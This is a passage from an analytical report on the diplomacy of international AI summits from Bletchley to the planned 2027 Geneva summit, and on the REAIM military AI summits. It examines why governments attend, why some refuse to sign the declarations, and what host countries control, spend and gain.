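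Relations with India were probably another motive. India's consul general in Shanghai, quoted in NDTV's *China Joins India's AI Impact Summit, Signalling Thaw In Tech Diplomacy*, linked China's decision to attend with the warmer relations that followed Prime Minister Modi's visit to China the previous August. This is the host's interpretation, and hosts may overestimate their own part in a guest's decision, but the timing is consistent with it. Six days before the summit opened, a Chinese vice foreign minister held a strategic dialogue with his Indian counterpart in New Delhi, in a "friendly, candid" manner according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Executive Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu and Indian Foreign Secretary* (2026). If the aim was to support a thaw, a modest delegation and a signature were enough.

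Nothing in these accounts resembles the American sales pitch. China has plenty of AI to sell, so if selling were its motive, it would likely have had a much more prominent presence.

### Middle powers

Middle powers, states other than the United States and China with significant diplomatic or technical influence, came to New Delhi worried after Trump threatened to take Greenland by force and cast doubt on NATO. Perrigo found delegates from Europe, Canada and India talking about training their own models, designing their own chips and relying less on Silicon Valley.

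How much they got depends on which kind of dependence they feared. A nationally owned data centre on home soil is a fair answer to the worry that private data will end up abroad, but it helps much less if the worry is that Washington might one day cut off new chips or software. The export rules whose repeal Kratsios welcomed had put India in a second tier. One administration wrote them, the next repealed them, and a later one could put India back in that tier.

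Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Perrigo interviewed, thinks the middle powers have little leverage because companies in the United States, and to a lesser extent China, build nearly all the most capable systems, so nobody needs the other governments' agreement. He may be right about leverage over the developers, but a government without it can still choose what it buys and from whom. Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies recommended that governments identify their dependencies and then spread their purchases among several suppliers and partners. A summit is a reasonable place to start doing this because many potential suppliers and partners attend.

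Some of these governments have also said what they want from AI diplomacy. In July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue on behalf of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about forty countries. He asked for AI that is firmly anchored in human rights, for processes that include companies and civil society, and for an honest recognition of threats such as arbitrary surveillance and disinformation, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The summits have done well at including companies and campaigners, whom they have invited from the beginning. They have done less to recognize threats, as the host governments moved on from risk.

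Switzerland has an additional reason to attend because it will host the next summit. Its president has called India a key partner for Geneva (Free Press Journal, *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership*, 2026).

### Developing countries

Kratsios told developing countries that they face two barriers that rich ones don't, a lack of finance and a lack of technical skill. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) is consistent with this but lists more barriers. Only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access, and 37% in Africa, against 67% worldwide. Governments there mostly have to use systems that foreign companies trained on foreign data, which often fit local languages and conditions badly.

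The best source on what African governments say they want is the AI strategy that the African Union's executive council endorsed in July 2024. Okolo and Raji summarise its aims as wider benefits from AI, stronger local skills and infrastructure, lower risks, and cooperation with industry and other countries. The risks it lists include environmental damage and the erosion of African languages and knowledge. African governments include reducing risk among their aims, alongside development, which weakens Kratsios's claim that attention to safety isolates developing countries. However, the risks they have in mind are mostly not the ones that Britain chose for the Bletchley summit.

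They got part of what they wanted in New Delhi. The American finance and volunteers would address the two barriers Kratsios named, if the money arrives. None of his programmes was for internet access, which many people would need before they could use the others. The companies' voluntary commitments, which the Indian government announced, included work on AI in under-represented languages, which addresses one of Okolo and Raji's complaints. The American offer both helps and hurts on dependence, their central worry, because a loan to buy American equipment makes the equipment affordable but ties the borrower to it.

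Governments also attend to gain a say in the rules. UN India's *UN chief concludes four-day India visit after AI Impact Summit address* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the opening ceremony that the future of AI "cannot be decided by a handful of countries". Far more developing countries endorsed the New Delhi text than any earlier one, but the leading companies and their home governments made their decisions elsewhere.

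### A measured comparison from the climate talks

Nobody seems to have done a statistical study of who attends the AI summits, and four meetings would provide little data. Kaya and Schofield (2020) studied attendance at the annual UN climate conferences in *Which Countries Send More Delegates To Climate Change Conferences?*, counting the delegates every state sent to each one from 1995 to 2015, which produced 4,011 observations. Delegation sizes varied greatly. In 2015 Canada sent 287 people to Paris, while Eritrea sent three.

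They tested six possible reasons why a country might send a bigger delegation: its resources, the nature of its institutions, its general visibility in world politics, practical matters such as distance, its activity in other environmental bodies, and its stake in the outcome. Their statistical model estimated the effects of all six together, allowing for differences between years and lasting differences between countries.

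Among developing countries, delegations grew with income only up to around $2,100 a head. Countries with better regulators and more democratic countries sent more people. Delegations were about 3% smaller for each extra thousand miles to the venue. The venue's appeal to tourists made no difference.

Oil exporters and countries with high emissions sent larger delegations, but vulnerability to climate change made hardly any difference. Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, sent delegations about 50% larger than those of similar countries. Countries with higher carbon emissions per head also sent more people, but the effect is small. On the published coefficient, doubling emissions per head goes with a delegation at most about 5% larger. (Kaya and Schofield describe a far bigger effect in their text, 6.7% for each 1% increase in emissions, but this misreads a coefficient that relates two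 logarithms.) Small island states and countries that had just suffered natural disasters did not send more people than otherwise similar countries.

Two of these results may be relevant to AI summits. First, the governments that sent large delegations were those with an industry to protect, and a delegation promoting an export programme in New Delhi seems similar to those of the oil exporters. Second, most measures of general visibility, such as G20 membership or a UN Security Council seat, had no clear effect. This is weak evidence against status as a motive, although these measures reflect the standing a country already has, and a state with little might be keener to gain some.

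The analogy with climate talks has limits. Kaya and Schofield explain how many people each country sends to those talks. Nearly every country sends somebody, because states that have joined the climate convention have a right to attend, whereas AI summits require an invitation. Climate delegates also negotiate for two weeks in many rooms at once, so a larger team can do more, while the text of an AI summit is almost finished before the guests arrive. Finally, oil exporters went to the climate talks partly to resist obligations, but AI summits impose none.

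The finding about distance might transfer most directly to AI summits. Bhutan and the Maldives endorsed the New Delhi text, though neither had endorsed an earlier summit text. Both are close to India, but India also has a great deal of influence over them, so proximity may not be the reason they endorsed it.

### Telling the motives apart

Selling can be distinguished from the other motives, at least in the American case, because only that motive predicts trade officials in the delegation, a list of offers and a speech addressed to buyers. Attempts to influence the text also leave evidence in the months of drafting before the summit. That evidence is clear for the EU, visible for China and not public for most other governments.

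Learning, status and reassuring voters are much harder to tell apart as motives. All three predict that a government will accept, send a minister if one is available, endorse a text that requires nothing of it and publish a photograph. Access to companies and money ought to be easier to identify as a motive, since deals are documented, but the host made most of the deals on record from New Delhi.

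Attendance alone is weak evidence of a government's motives. The United States has attended all four summits, but its motives changed almost completely between Bletchley and New Delhi. At Bletchley it endorsed a text about catastrophic risk, while in New Delhi its delegation called the focus on such risks an obstacle and came to make sales.

Kaya and Schofield could count climate delegates because the climate secretariat publishes their names. If the hosts of AI summits did the same, and also listed each delegate's ministry, researchers could distinguish governments that sent regulators from those that sent trade officials.

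## Why do some governments attend and then refuse to sign?

In February 2026 Spain and India each hosted an AI summit that ended in a non-binding declaration. In A Coruña, where the subject was military AI, 50 of the 85 governments present had not endorsed the text when the meeting closed. In New Delhi, two weeks later, only around ten of more than a hundred governments did not endorse the declaration. The contents probably explain more of the difference, because the Spanish text listed things that armed forces should do, while the Indian one mostly listed things to take note of. Legal risk can't explain it, since neither text was binding.

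### Breadth against strictness

A host can usually have a demanding text or a long list of signatories, but not both. The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) studied a similar problem with treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. Other scholars had found that states keep most of their treaty promises, even with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but disputed the conclusion, arguing that states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They judged a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it moves its members from what they would have done without it. A high rate of compliance can simply mean that the treaty is shallow. Similarly, a summit can attract many signatories because its text requires little of them.

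Arild Underdal, a Norwegian political scientist, called the other side of this trade-off the "law of the least ambitious programme". A group that needs every member's consent can go only as far as its least enthusiastic member will accept. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, point out that this holds only under certain conditions, including unanimity. Summit declarations don't need unanimity, since a government that dislikes the text can decline to sign. But a host that wants every government to sign in effect gives the most reluctant one a veto.

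Hovi and Sprinz also observe that when talks fail, states often fall back on an older arrangement. A state therefore loses little by refusing to sign at a summit. Britain could turn down the Paris statement and still point to the texts it had endorsed at Bletchley and in Seoul.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose that five states are considering a declaration of strictness *s*, and that *c* is how much each unit of strictness hurts a given state. A state signs if *c* × *s* is at most 6, where 6 represents what it gains by signing, such as the host's goodwill and a good headline at home. The five values of *c* are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10. Suppose also that rules on AI hurt most where the AI companies are, so that each state's share of frontier AI is proportional to its *c*. The state with *c* = 10 then has 10/21, or 48%, of frontier AI.

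| Strictness | Costs of the states that sign | Signatures | Signatories' share of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 | 5 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 | 52% |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 29% |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 2 | 14% |

Raising the strictness from *s* = 0.6 to *s* = 2 loses two of the five signatories, and those two have 71% of the frontier AI. The number of signatories can also rise without increasing the share of frontier AI covered. If ten states with no AI industry and a cost of 0.1 each also attended, they would sign anything up to a strictness of 60. At *s* = 2, the host could then announce 13 signatories instead of three, but their share of frontier AI would still be 29%.

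The United States and, to a lesser extent, China build nearly all of the most capable AI systems, so their two signatures matter more to a text's reach than most of the other signatures combined. But they are poor evidence of how strict it is, because the easiest way to get both countries to sign is to write a text that requires almost nothing.

### China and the Seoul ministers' statement

China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministers' statement, although Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) lists it among the governments at the ministers' sessions. China was also absent from the Seoul Declaration, which leaders had adopted the day before, but the hosts had invited it only to the ministerial meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI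 Seoul Summit*. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, describes China as refraining from signing that declaration, which makes its absence sound like a snub.

The Seoul ministers' statement was stricter than the Bletchley Declaration in ways that would matter to a country with its own frontier developers. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the ministers recognised "our increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models that were built in their countries and could pose severe risks. They planned to share evaluation datasets and write testing guidelines through their AI safety institutes, and to work out thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit.

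Beijing seems never to have publicly explained its decision. The illustration predicts that a stricter text would lose one of the two most important states, but it does not easily explain why Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the same summit. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, reports that the companies promised to publish the thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The ministers promised nothing as strict. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) treats Zhipu's signature as a sign of continued engagement by the private sector, and the company is unlikely to have signed against its government's wishes.

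The United States also signed, which is hard to explain if the burden of signing simply grows with the size of a country's AI industry, since most of the companies whose models outsiders would evaluate were American. Downs and colleagues' idea of depth explains why it signed. The burden depends on how far the text is from what a state is already doing. The Biden administration already had a safety institute and already required some companies to report on their most powerful models, so the text added little to American policy. A large AI industry increases the burden only if its government has left the industry alone.

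Procedure may have mattered as much as content. The ministers wrote that they were "building upon" priorities discussed on the first day, in a session without China. China had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, based on equality among countries, and Natorski reports that some scholars interpreted it as a response to Western-led efforts. Endorsing a statement that built on a meeting it was left out of would have been hard to reconcile with that position. This is a guess, but it would explain why Beijing could accept Zhipu's promises but not the ministers' plans, and why it signed in Paris, where it was a full participant.

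### The United States and Britain in Paris

The Paris statement required almost no action from governments. Computer Weekly quotes the passage closest to the dispute, in which the signatories call for a "global reflection" on a long list of subjects, including safety, sustainable development, human rights, "gender equality" and "linguistic diversity". Signing would not have obliged Washington to change its policy on any of them.

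The United States declined to explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS lists the reported reasons as too much emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity and diversity. These reports are plausible because the new administration had spent its first three weeks removing diversity programmes from the federal government. Signing a text that contained words it was deleting at home would have been embarrassing, however strict or lenient the text was about AI.

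Baroness Twycross, a minister, set out Britain's reasons five months later in a letter to another peer, *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham* (2025). She wrote that the government agreed with much of the text but found that it lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. Natorski attributes both refusals to the words "inclusive and sustainable", but this can't be right for Britain, which signed a separate agreement on sustainability at the same summit.

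Taken at face value, Britain's complaint was that the text was too weak. No state in the illustration refuses for that reason, because a weaker text is always easier to sign there. Real governments might refuse if they think an empty statement will take the place of a better one. Britain may have had this concern, since it had hosted the summit that put severe risks on the agenda.

Britain's later behaviour casts some doubt on this explanation. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists Britain among the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which is hardly tougher on security than the Paris one. Its paragraph on security includes the statement that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recommends voluntary measures led by industry. If Britain refused to sign in Paris because the declaration avoided the hard questions, it should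 have refused in New Delhi for the same reason.

Britain probably had real reservations in Paris, and the American refusal made it easier to act on them. A lone Western refusal would have caused a row with France, but most of the attention went to Vice President Vance, who was there. Britain and the United States have made the same choice at all four AI summits, which raises the suspicion that Britain was following Washington. Downing Street denied this at the time, and BusinessCloud quoted a spokesperson as saying, "This isn't about the US." The denial has some support from A Coruña, where Britain signed a text on military AI that the United States rejected.

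### The United States in New Delhi

The same administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration a year later, so a change of government can't explain the difference. The declaration's text is consistent with Kratsios's rejection of global governance.

The revised draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February 2026 matches the final wording apart from small corrections. It never uses "inclusive", "sustainable", "diversity", "gender" or "human rights", the words that reportedly caused the trouble in Paris. The participants undertake to foster shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty", and they take note of a charter on access to AI resources as "a voluntary and non-binding framework". The text contains no thresholds for severe risk, no external evaluations and no promise by governments to test anything. It also sets up none of the central control that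 Kratsios objected to.

Governments had changed how much they volunteered to do. MeriTalk, a news service covering American government technology, took the signature as a sign of a global shift toward voluntary safety measures, but the Bletchley and Seoul texts were voluntary too.

India's IT minister had said openly that he wanted as many signatories as possible. That choice again limited the declaration to what the least enthusiastic party, the United States, would accept, as Underdal's law predicts. Downs and colleagues would expect the signatories to comply very well with the declaration, because it contains so little that a government could break.

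The comparison between Paris and New Delhi is the best evidence that wording decides signatures, because the same government was responding to a different text. This evidence is imperfect, though, because the American delegation had also come to New Delhi to sell technology, which gave it another reason to sign the host's declaration.

### Three summits on military AI

The REAIM summits on responsible AI in the military domain are a better test of whether stricter texts deter governments from signing, because each text was meant to be more practical than the one before.

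| | The Hague, February 2023 | Seoul, September 2024 | A Coruña, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Call to Action | Blueprint for Action | Pathways to Action |
| Countries attending | Over 80 | 96 | 85 |
| Countries endorsing | About 60 | 61 | 35 on the day, 45 later |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The counts vary a little between sources, as they do for the AI summits. For The Hague, Courthouse News' *Countries sign military AI pact at historic summit, but is it enough?* gives 60 signatories and about 20 countries that attended without signing, while Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives 57 signatories. The Seoul figures come from a Korean news report, *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). By these numbers,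 about three quarters of the governments present signed in The Hague, 64% in Seoul and 41% in A Coruña on the day.

The Hague text was easy to sign. Its central pledge was "to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions when armed forces use AI, and Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence* called the text "modest". The Blueprint agreed in Seoul went further by covering what kinds of risk assessment states should make and including a clause on nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* quotes the clause as saying that states should "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning their use.

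China attended the Seoul summit but did not endorse its final document. India and Israel made the same choice, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024), and the organisers had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. The nuclear clause is the usual explanation for China's decision, because the White House had already disclosed that Beijing would not make such a commitment. Yet when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima two months after the summit, they jointly affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This suggests that Beijing could accept the principle, at least in a text negotiated directly with Washington.

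Chinese officials have never confirmed any of this. The spokesperson Mao Ning answered a question about the summit by listing China's principles for governing AI, ending with "uphold multilateralism" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024)). At The Hague, China had recommended working through the UN and still signed the first text, so that preference alone may not explain its refusal in Seoul.

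Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in Seoul that "by going too fast, too soon," many countries might not want to engage (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*). The A Coruña result appears to support him. His UNIDIR colleague Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

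The text is less alarming than this suggests. The Pathways to Action, published by REAIM, makes a real demand when it asks states to "maintain audit trails and documentation" over the life of a system. It also asks them to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, but only as their existing obligations require. Much of the rest is worded softly. States should "consider" risk assessments, "encourage" the appointment of a national official for responsible AI, and share information where this is consistent with national security. The text no longer includes the nuclear clause. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, adds that only two of the five core recommendations from the summits' own expert commission survived. The three left out were a binding agreement on nuclear control, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts.

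The Pathways were therefore stricter than the Blueprint in some respects but less strict in the most sensitive one, and fewer governments signed them. Strictness can explain only part of the drop in signatures. Several attendees told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign any joint agreement.

A later list of 45 signatories to the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) gives this some support. It includes every EU member except Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia, all on the EU's eastern side. The first four rely heavily on American protection against Russia, which gave them reason not to join a text that Washington had just declined. However, Finland signed despite having a longer border with Russia than any of them, and some of the five may not have sent anyone to Spain.

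The same list shows that a missing name does not always mean a refusal. Ten countries joined after the summit closed, so some of the governments missing on the day were just slow to sign.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem to Waldersee as a "prisoner's dilemma": governments want responsible limits but fear limiting themselves while their adversaries do not. The illustration treats each state's cost as fixed, but in military AI a state gives up more by accepting a limit if its rival has refused the same limit. At *s* = 1.2, the state with cost 5 only just signs the text (5 × 1.2 = 6). If the absence of the state with cost 10 raises that cost from 5 to 6, the product becomes 7.2 and the state drops out as well. The signatories' share of the total then falls from 52% to 29%, though the text is unchanged. Something like this may have happened in A Coruña after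 both superpowers declined, though no government has said so.

### Refusal as a message

The illustration doesn't hold for a government that gains by refusing to sign. Covering this case means replacing the 6 with a benefit *b* that differs between states and can be negative, because some audience at home or abroad would punish a signature or reward a refusal. A state with a negative *b* won't sign any text, even one with a strictness of zero, so a host can't win it over by weakening the draft.

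The American refusal in Paris largely fits this pattern. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). He also warned other governments against cheap technology from authoritarian states, saying that partnering with such suppliers "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" (DW). The warning was plainly aimed at China and its customers, and signing the same declaration as China an hour or two later would have weakened the speech. Refusing also brought attention, since CSIS found that the countries that did not sign dominated the news.

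China's state media also made use of the refusal. CGTN's *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025) contrasted the two countries with 61 signatories "including China". Beijing gained an advantage from a statement that required almost nothing of it, which suggests that its own *b* in Paris was well above zero.

One can imagine an audience for any refusal, so a fair test of this explanation is whether the government drew attention to its decision. The American refusal passes, but the British one doesn't, because Britain explained itself in a few dry sentences and said that it agreed with most of the text. China's refusal at the Seoul military summit doesn't pass either. The state newspaper Global Times, in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), complained that Reuters and other foreign media had "hyped" it. A government that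 wanted its refusal noticed would hardly have minded the coverage, so Beijing probably objected to something in the text or to the way the hosts had drafted it.

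## What does a host control, and what does it gain?

The host chooses the subject, guests and date before other governments can object to the summit text. The host's gains from the meeting depend largely on choices like these.

### Why guests accept a chair's lead

In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, the Swedish political scientist Jonas Tallberg explains why states let one state run a negotiation. Bargaining among equals tends to go wrong in three ways. The agenda becomes overcrowded or never settles. Negotiators hide what they would accept, so they can miss a deal that would suit everyone. And nobody can speak for the group to outsiders. States therefore ask a chair to manage the agenda, broker compromises and represent the group.

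The chair learns privately what each party wants and controls the procedure. Tallberg (2009) concludes in *Formal leadership* that chairs make agreement more likely and can also pull it towards the outcome they prefer. His main evidence is the European Union, whose member governments take turns holding the presidency. He found that they used it as a platform for political influence, and he also addresses the objection that the EU is a special case.

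The host of an AI summit has one advantage over an EU presidency because it chooses who attends, while the presidency must seat every member state. But EU governments need decisions from their meetings, whereas a summit guest can reject the text and lose almost nothing. The host can move the text a long way towards its own preference, as long as the guests it most wants will still accept it.

Trust also limits what a host can do. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020) found in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* that a chair of global climate negotiations can go beyond running the procedure and mediate on the substance only if the parties consent, which they do when they think the chair is competent and acting in everyone's interest. The second condition is awkward for hosts of AI summits, who usually want to promote their own technology industry in the same week.

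### The host's instruments

A host can use the summit's name to tell guests its subject before they see an agenda. Britain put "safety" in the name, France "action" and India "impact". South Korea and Switzerland used only the names of their host cities, Seoul and Geneva. Katharina Frey, a Swiss foreign ministry adviser, attributed the Swiss choice to the country's "core values of neutrality", according to ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026). A city name offends nobody, but the host gives up the easiest way to tell guests what the meeting is for.

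Britain used the guest list to include China in the broad declaration at Bletchley but not in the more sensitive talks. It invited ministers from the whole group on the first day. On the second day it invited only a smaller group of leaders, who agreed their own statement on safety testing. Velasco and colleagues note that the same leaders' group met again, online, for the Seoul summit. China took no part in that session.

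That arrangement probably helped the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at home. His predecessor Liz Truss had urged him to withdraw China's invitation, and he replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. India, by contrast, opened its exhibition to anyone who registered but controlled who entered the leaders' plenary.

Working groups share the months of preparation, and the host chooses their topics. France had five groups: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. India had seven: human capital; inclusion; safe and trusted AI; science; resilience, innovation and efficiency; access to AI resources; and economic and social development. Severe risks had been the main subject at Bletchley, but they were only part of one group's work in Paris and in New Delhi. No government had to argue against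 discussing severe risks to bring about this change. Velasco and colleagues also warn that parallel groups can lose touch with one another and require a lot of staff.

The host writes the first draft of the declaration, and its leader's prestige helps win support for it. When a president or prime minister has publicly staked their reputation on a summit, the host's negotiators can use that to get commitments from guests who don't want to embarrass the leader. France had this advantage in full but still couldn't persuade Washington, which objected partly to the declaration's wording.

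A host can share the chair with another state to gain something it lacks. South Korea had six months to prepare, and co-hosting with Britain gave it an existing format and the same participants as Bletchley. Britain kept some influence over the text. Henry de Zoete, who had led the British work on Bletchley, was also Britain's co-lead negotiator for Seoul. France made India its co-chair for a different reason. Two Swiss government departments later judged that, apart from India's, few representatives of developing countries had come to Paris, so having Prime Minister Modi beside President Macron made up for a gap in attendance. India used the occasion to announce that it would host the next summit.

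Side events let a host add to the summit week without expanding the negotiation, and let other organisations pay for part of the week. Timing can save money too. Switzerland timed its summit to coincide with AI for Good, a yearly conference of the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, which draws more than 5,000 people to Geneva. According to SSRC's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, PAIRS, a symposium on public participation in AI, will take place alongside them. A poor date can lose guests, and India may have lost some by holding its summit at the Lunar New Year.

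Finally, a host has a say in who hosts the next summit. The best evidence for how this works is *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a set of draft cabinet papers by UVEK (the department responsible for communications) and EDA (the foreign ministry), which the Swiss authorities released in response to a freedom of information request. The papers describe an unwritten custom by which the current host helps to choose its successor.

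Swiss officials had been in touch with the Indian organisers since December 2024, and they pressed harder once they learned that other countries also wanted to host the 2027 summit. Switzerland took a co-chair's role in the Indian working groups, planned a joint event at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and budgeted 130,000 francs for its campaign, including a stand at the New Delhi exhibition. In December 2025 India had still given only "certain positive signals", and the officials expected no answer until shortly before the New Delhi summit. Whether or not India intended this, the delay kept Switzerland helping it until the summit opened.

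### What each host paid and what it got

According to the same papers, Bletchley cost about 43 million francs. That is some 430,000 francs for each of the hundred or so people expected, although ministers brought staff and a good part of the money presumably went on protecting leaders. In return, Britain got its guests to take up a subject they had barely discussed at that level before, secured a declaration endorsed by both the United States and China, and gained a new national institute. Its standing lasted longer than its control of the subject, which later hosts widened. If Sunak hoped for credit from voters, he didn't get enough to stop his party losing the general election eight months later.

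The Swiss officials thought South Korea's summit was far less visible than Bletchley and Paris, and called it more modest in size and rank. South Korea's main gain was a set of safety commitments by companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, which Velasco and colleagues consider the first such geographically broad agreement among advanced AI developers. South Korea had to share the credit with Britain.

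The officials put the cost of the Paris summit at 13 million euros, excluding security, in mid-2025, and at about 11 million francs six months later, without explaining the change. They thought France benefited from presenting itself as a centre of technology, and from preparations that pushed French companies and public bodies to pay attention to AI. France gained less diplomatically, because the American and British refusals to sign the summit declaration dominated the headlines.

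India probably gained the most standing, given how many governments came and endorsed its text. Campaigners who later advised the Swiss credited India with bringing in more organisations from developing countries than earlier hosts had. The open access also made the summit disorderly.

### Money announced and money already planned

The largest figures from any summit are for investment. According to the Swiss officials, the main players in Paris outbid one another with pledges in the hundreds of billions. Macron announced 109 billion euros for AI in France on the eve of the meeting. The largest part, 30 to 50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a data centre campus, was based on an agreement the two governments had signed a few days earlier.

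The European Commission then presented a plan to mobilise 200 billion euros, but much of the money was not new. Companies and investors had already pledged 150 billion of it, and the Commission said its own initial contribution would come from existing EU programmes.

The investment pledges around the New Delhi summit were a similar mixture of old and new. Google had announced 15 billion dollars for India in October 2025 and Microsoft 17.5 billion that December, both well before the summit. During the summit week, the Indian conglomerate Reliance promised 110 billion dollars over seven years, and another, Adani, promised 100 billion by 2035. These announcements were new, but Adani was already Google's partner on a large data centre in Visakhapatnam, so some of its pledge may overlap with earlier plans. A pledge that runs to 2035 also can't be checked for a long time.

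None of these figures measures how much investment the summit itself brought in. Companies build data centres where they can get power, land and customers, and a conference changes none of those. It can give a company a reason to announce in February instead of May, and it gives ministers a reason to clear a stalled permit. Only the second would affect the investment itself, and neither government has published evidence that projects moved country or started earlier because of the meeting. A cautious reading is that France and India gained publicity for their investment climate, plus an unknown and probably small share of the money.

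### Switzerland's calculation

Switzerland is the only host whose reasoning before the event is on paper. Its officials wanted to promote Swiss research, encourage small firms to adopt AI, use AI to support international law, and present the country as a bridge-builder between rival powers. Their most candid argument was about protecting Geneva. They wrote that UN headquarters was trying to pull digital policy towards New York, that other countries, particularly in the Gulf, were attracting international organisations to their own cities, and that American policy was shrinking those still in Geneva.

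Swiss officials recommended a summit of ministers over a summit of leaders. Heads of government would add several million francs in security and protocol costs, and the officials doubted that the extra attention would justify the expense in a country without a powerful president. President Parmelin nonetheless told the New Delhi meeting that Switzerland was ready to welcome "global leaders", according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

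The draft budget from December 2025 looked like this:

| Item | Francs |
|---|---|
| Venue, event agency, logistics and basic security | 2,900,000 |
| Opening, closing, sessions and catering | 600,000 |
| Publicity | 575,000 |
| Exhibition areas and evening reception | 455,000 |
| Preparation, including the campaign to win the summit | 355,000 |
| Reserve of 10% | 488,500 |
| **Total** | **5,373,500** |

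These lines include 85,000 francs for the working groups that are supposed to prepare the results, and 375,000 for lunches and coffee for about 2,200 people. The comparison is a little unfair because the table leaves out officials' salaries. But the budget pays for staging a meeting, so the host's influence on the text has to come from its officials' time.

The government had decided that the summit must be held without extra federal money. That left a gap of about 2 million francs. By December, cantons, companies, foundations and universities had promised 2.5 million, some of it only orally.

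Under the draft sponsorship terms, a sponsor paying 250,000 francs or more would get a speaker on a panel in the official programme, six places at the core summit and two at a dinner for senior executives. Even a sponsor paying 5,000 francs would get one place at the core summit, for which the organisers did not otherwise plan to sell tickets.

In August 2026 the Swiss government announced that sponsors' money would not influence the Geneva summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Under this rule, sponsors can't buy a paragraph of the declaration. The draft sponsorship terms offered them access and a chance to speak, though the government may have changed those terms since. It is less clear whether the "official agenda" includes places on panels.

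The same announcement gave the summit its motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. These are broad enough to suit almost any guest, and BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the official page of the Swiss communications office, says the framework is meant to leave room for new developments. Parmelin had been more specific in New Delhi, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. He told reporters that Geneva would concentrate on AI and international law, which neither priority mentions, and urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers didn't end up governing AI.

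The cabinet appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate in charge of overall coordination. She ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She is a sensible choice by both Tallberg's criteria and Walker and Biedenkopf's, since CERN's members trusted her with two full terms and she represents no AI company or great power. However, she has to work with a small organisation. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the responsible minister, Albert Rösti, predicted success despite a rather small budget.

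Preparation has otherwise consisted largely of meetings officially labelled "Road to Geneva". One of them brought digital security companies and researchers to Lausanne that same month (ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The business association digitalswitzerland, an official partner, is preparing a large side event and a national AI action plan (digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*). These are the domestic gains the officials had hoped for, and they may arrive whatever the ministers agree.

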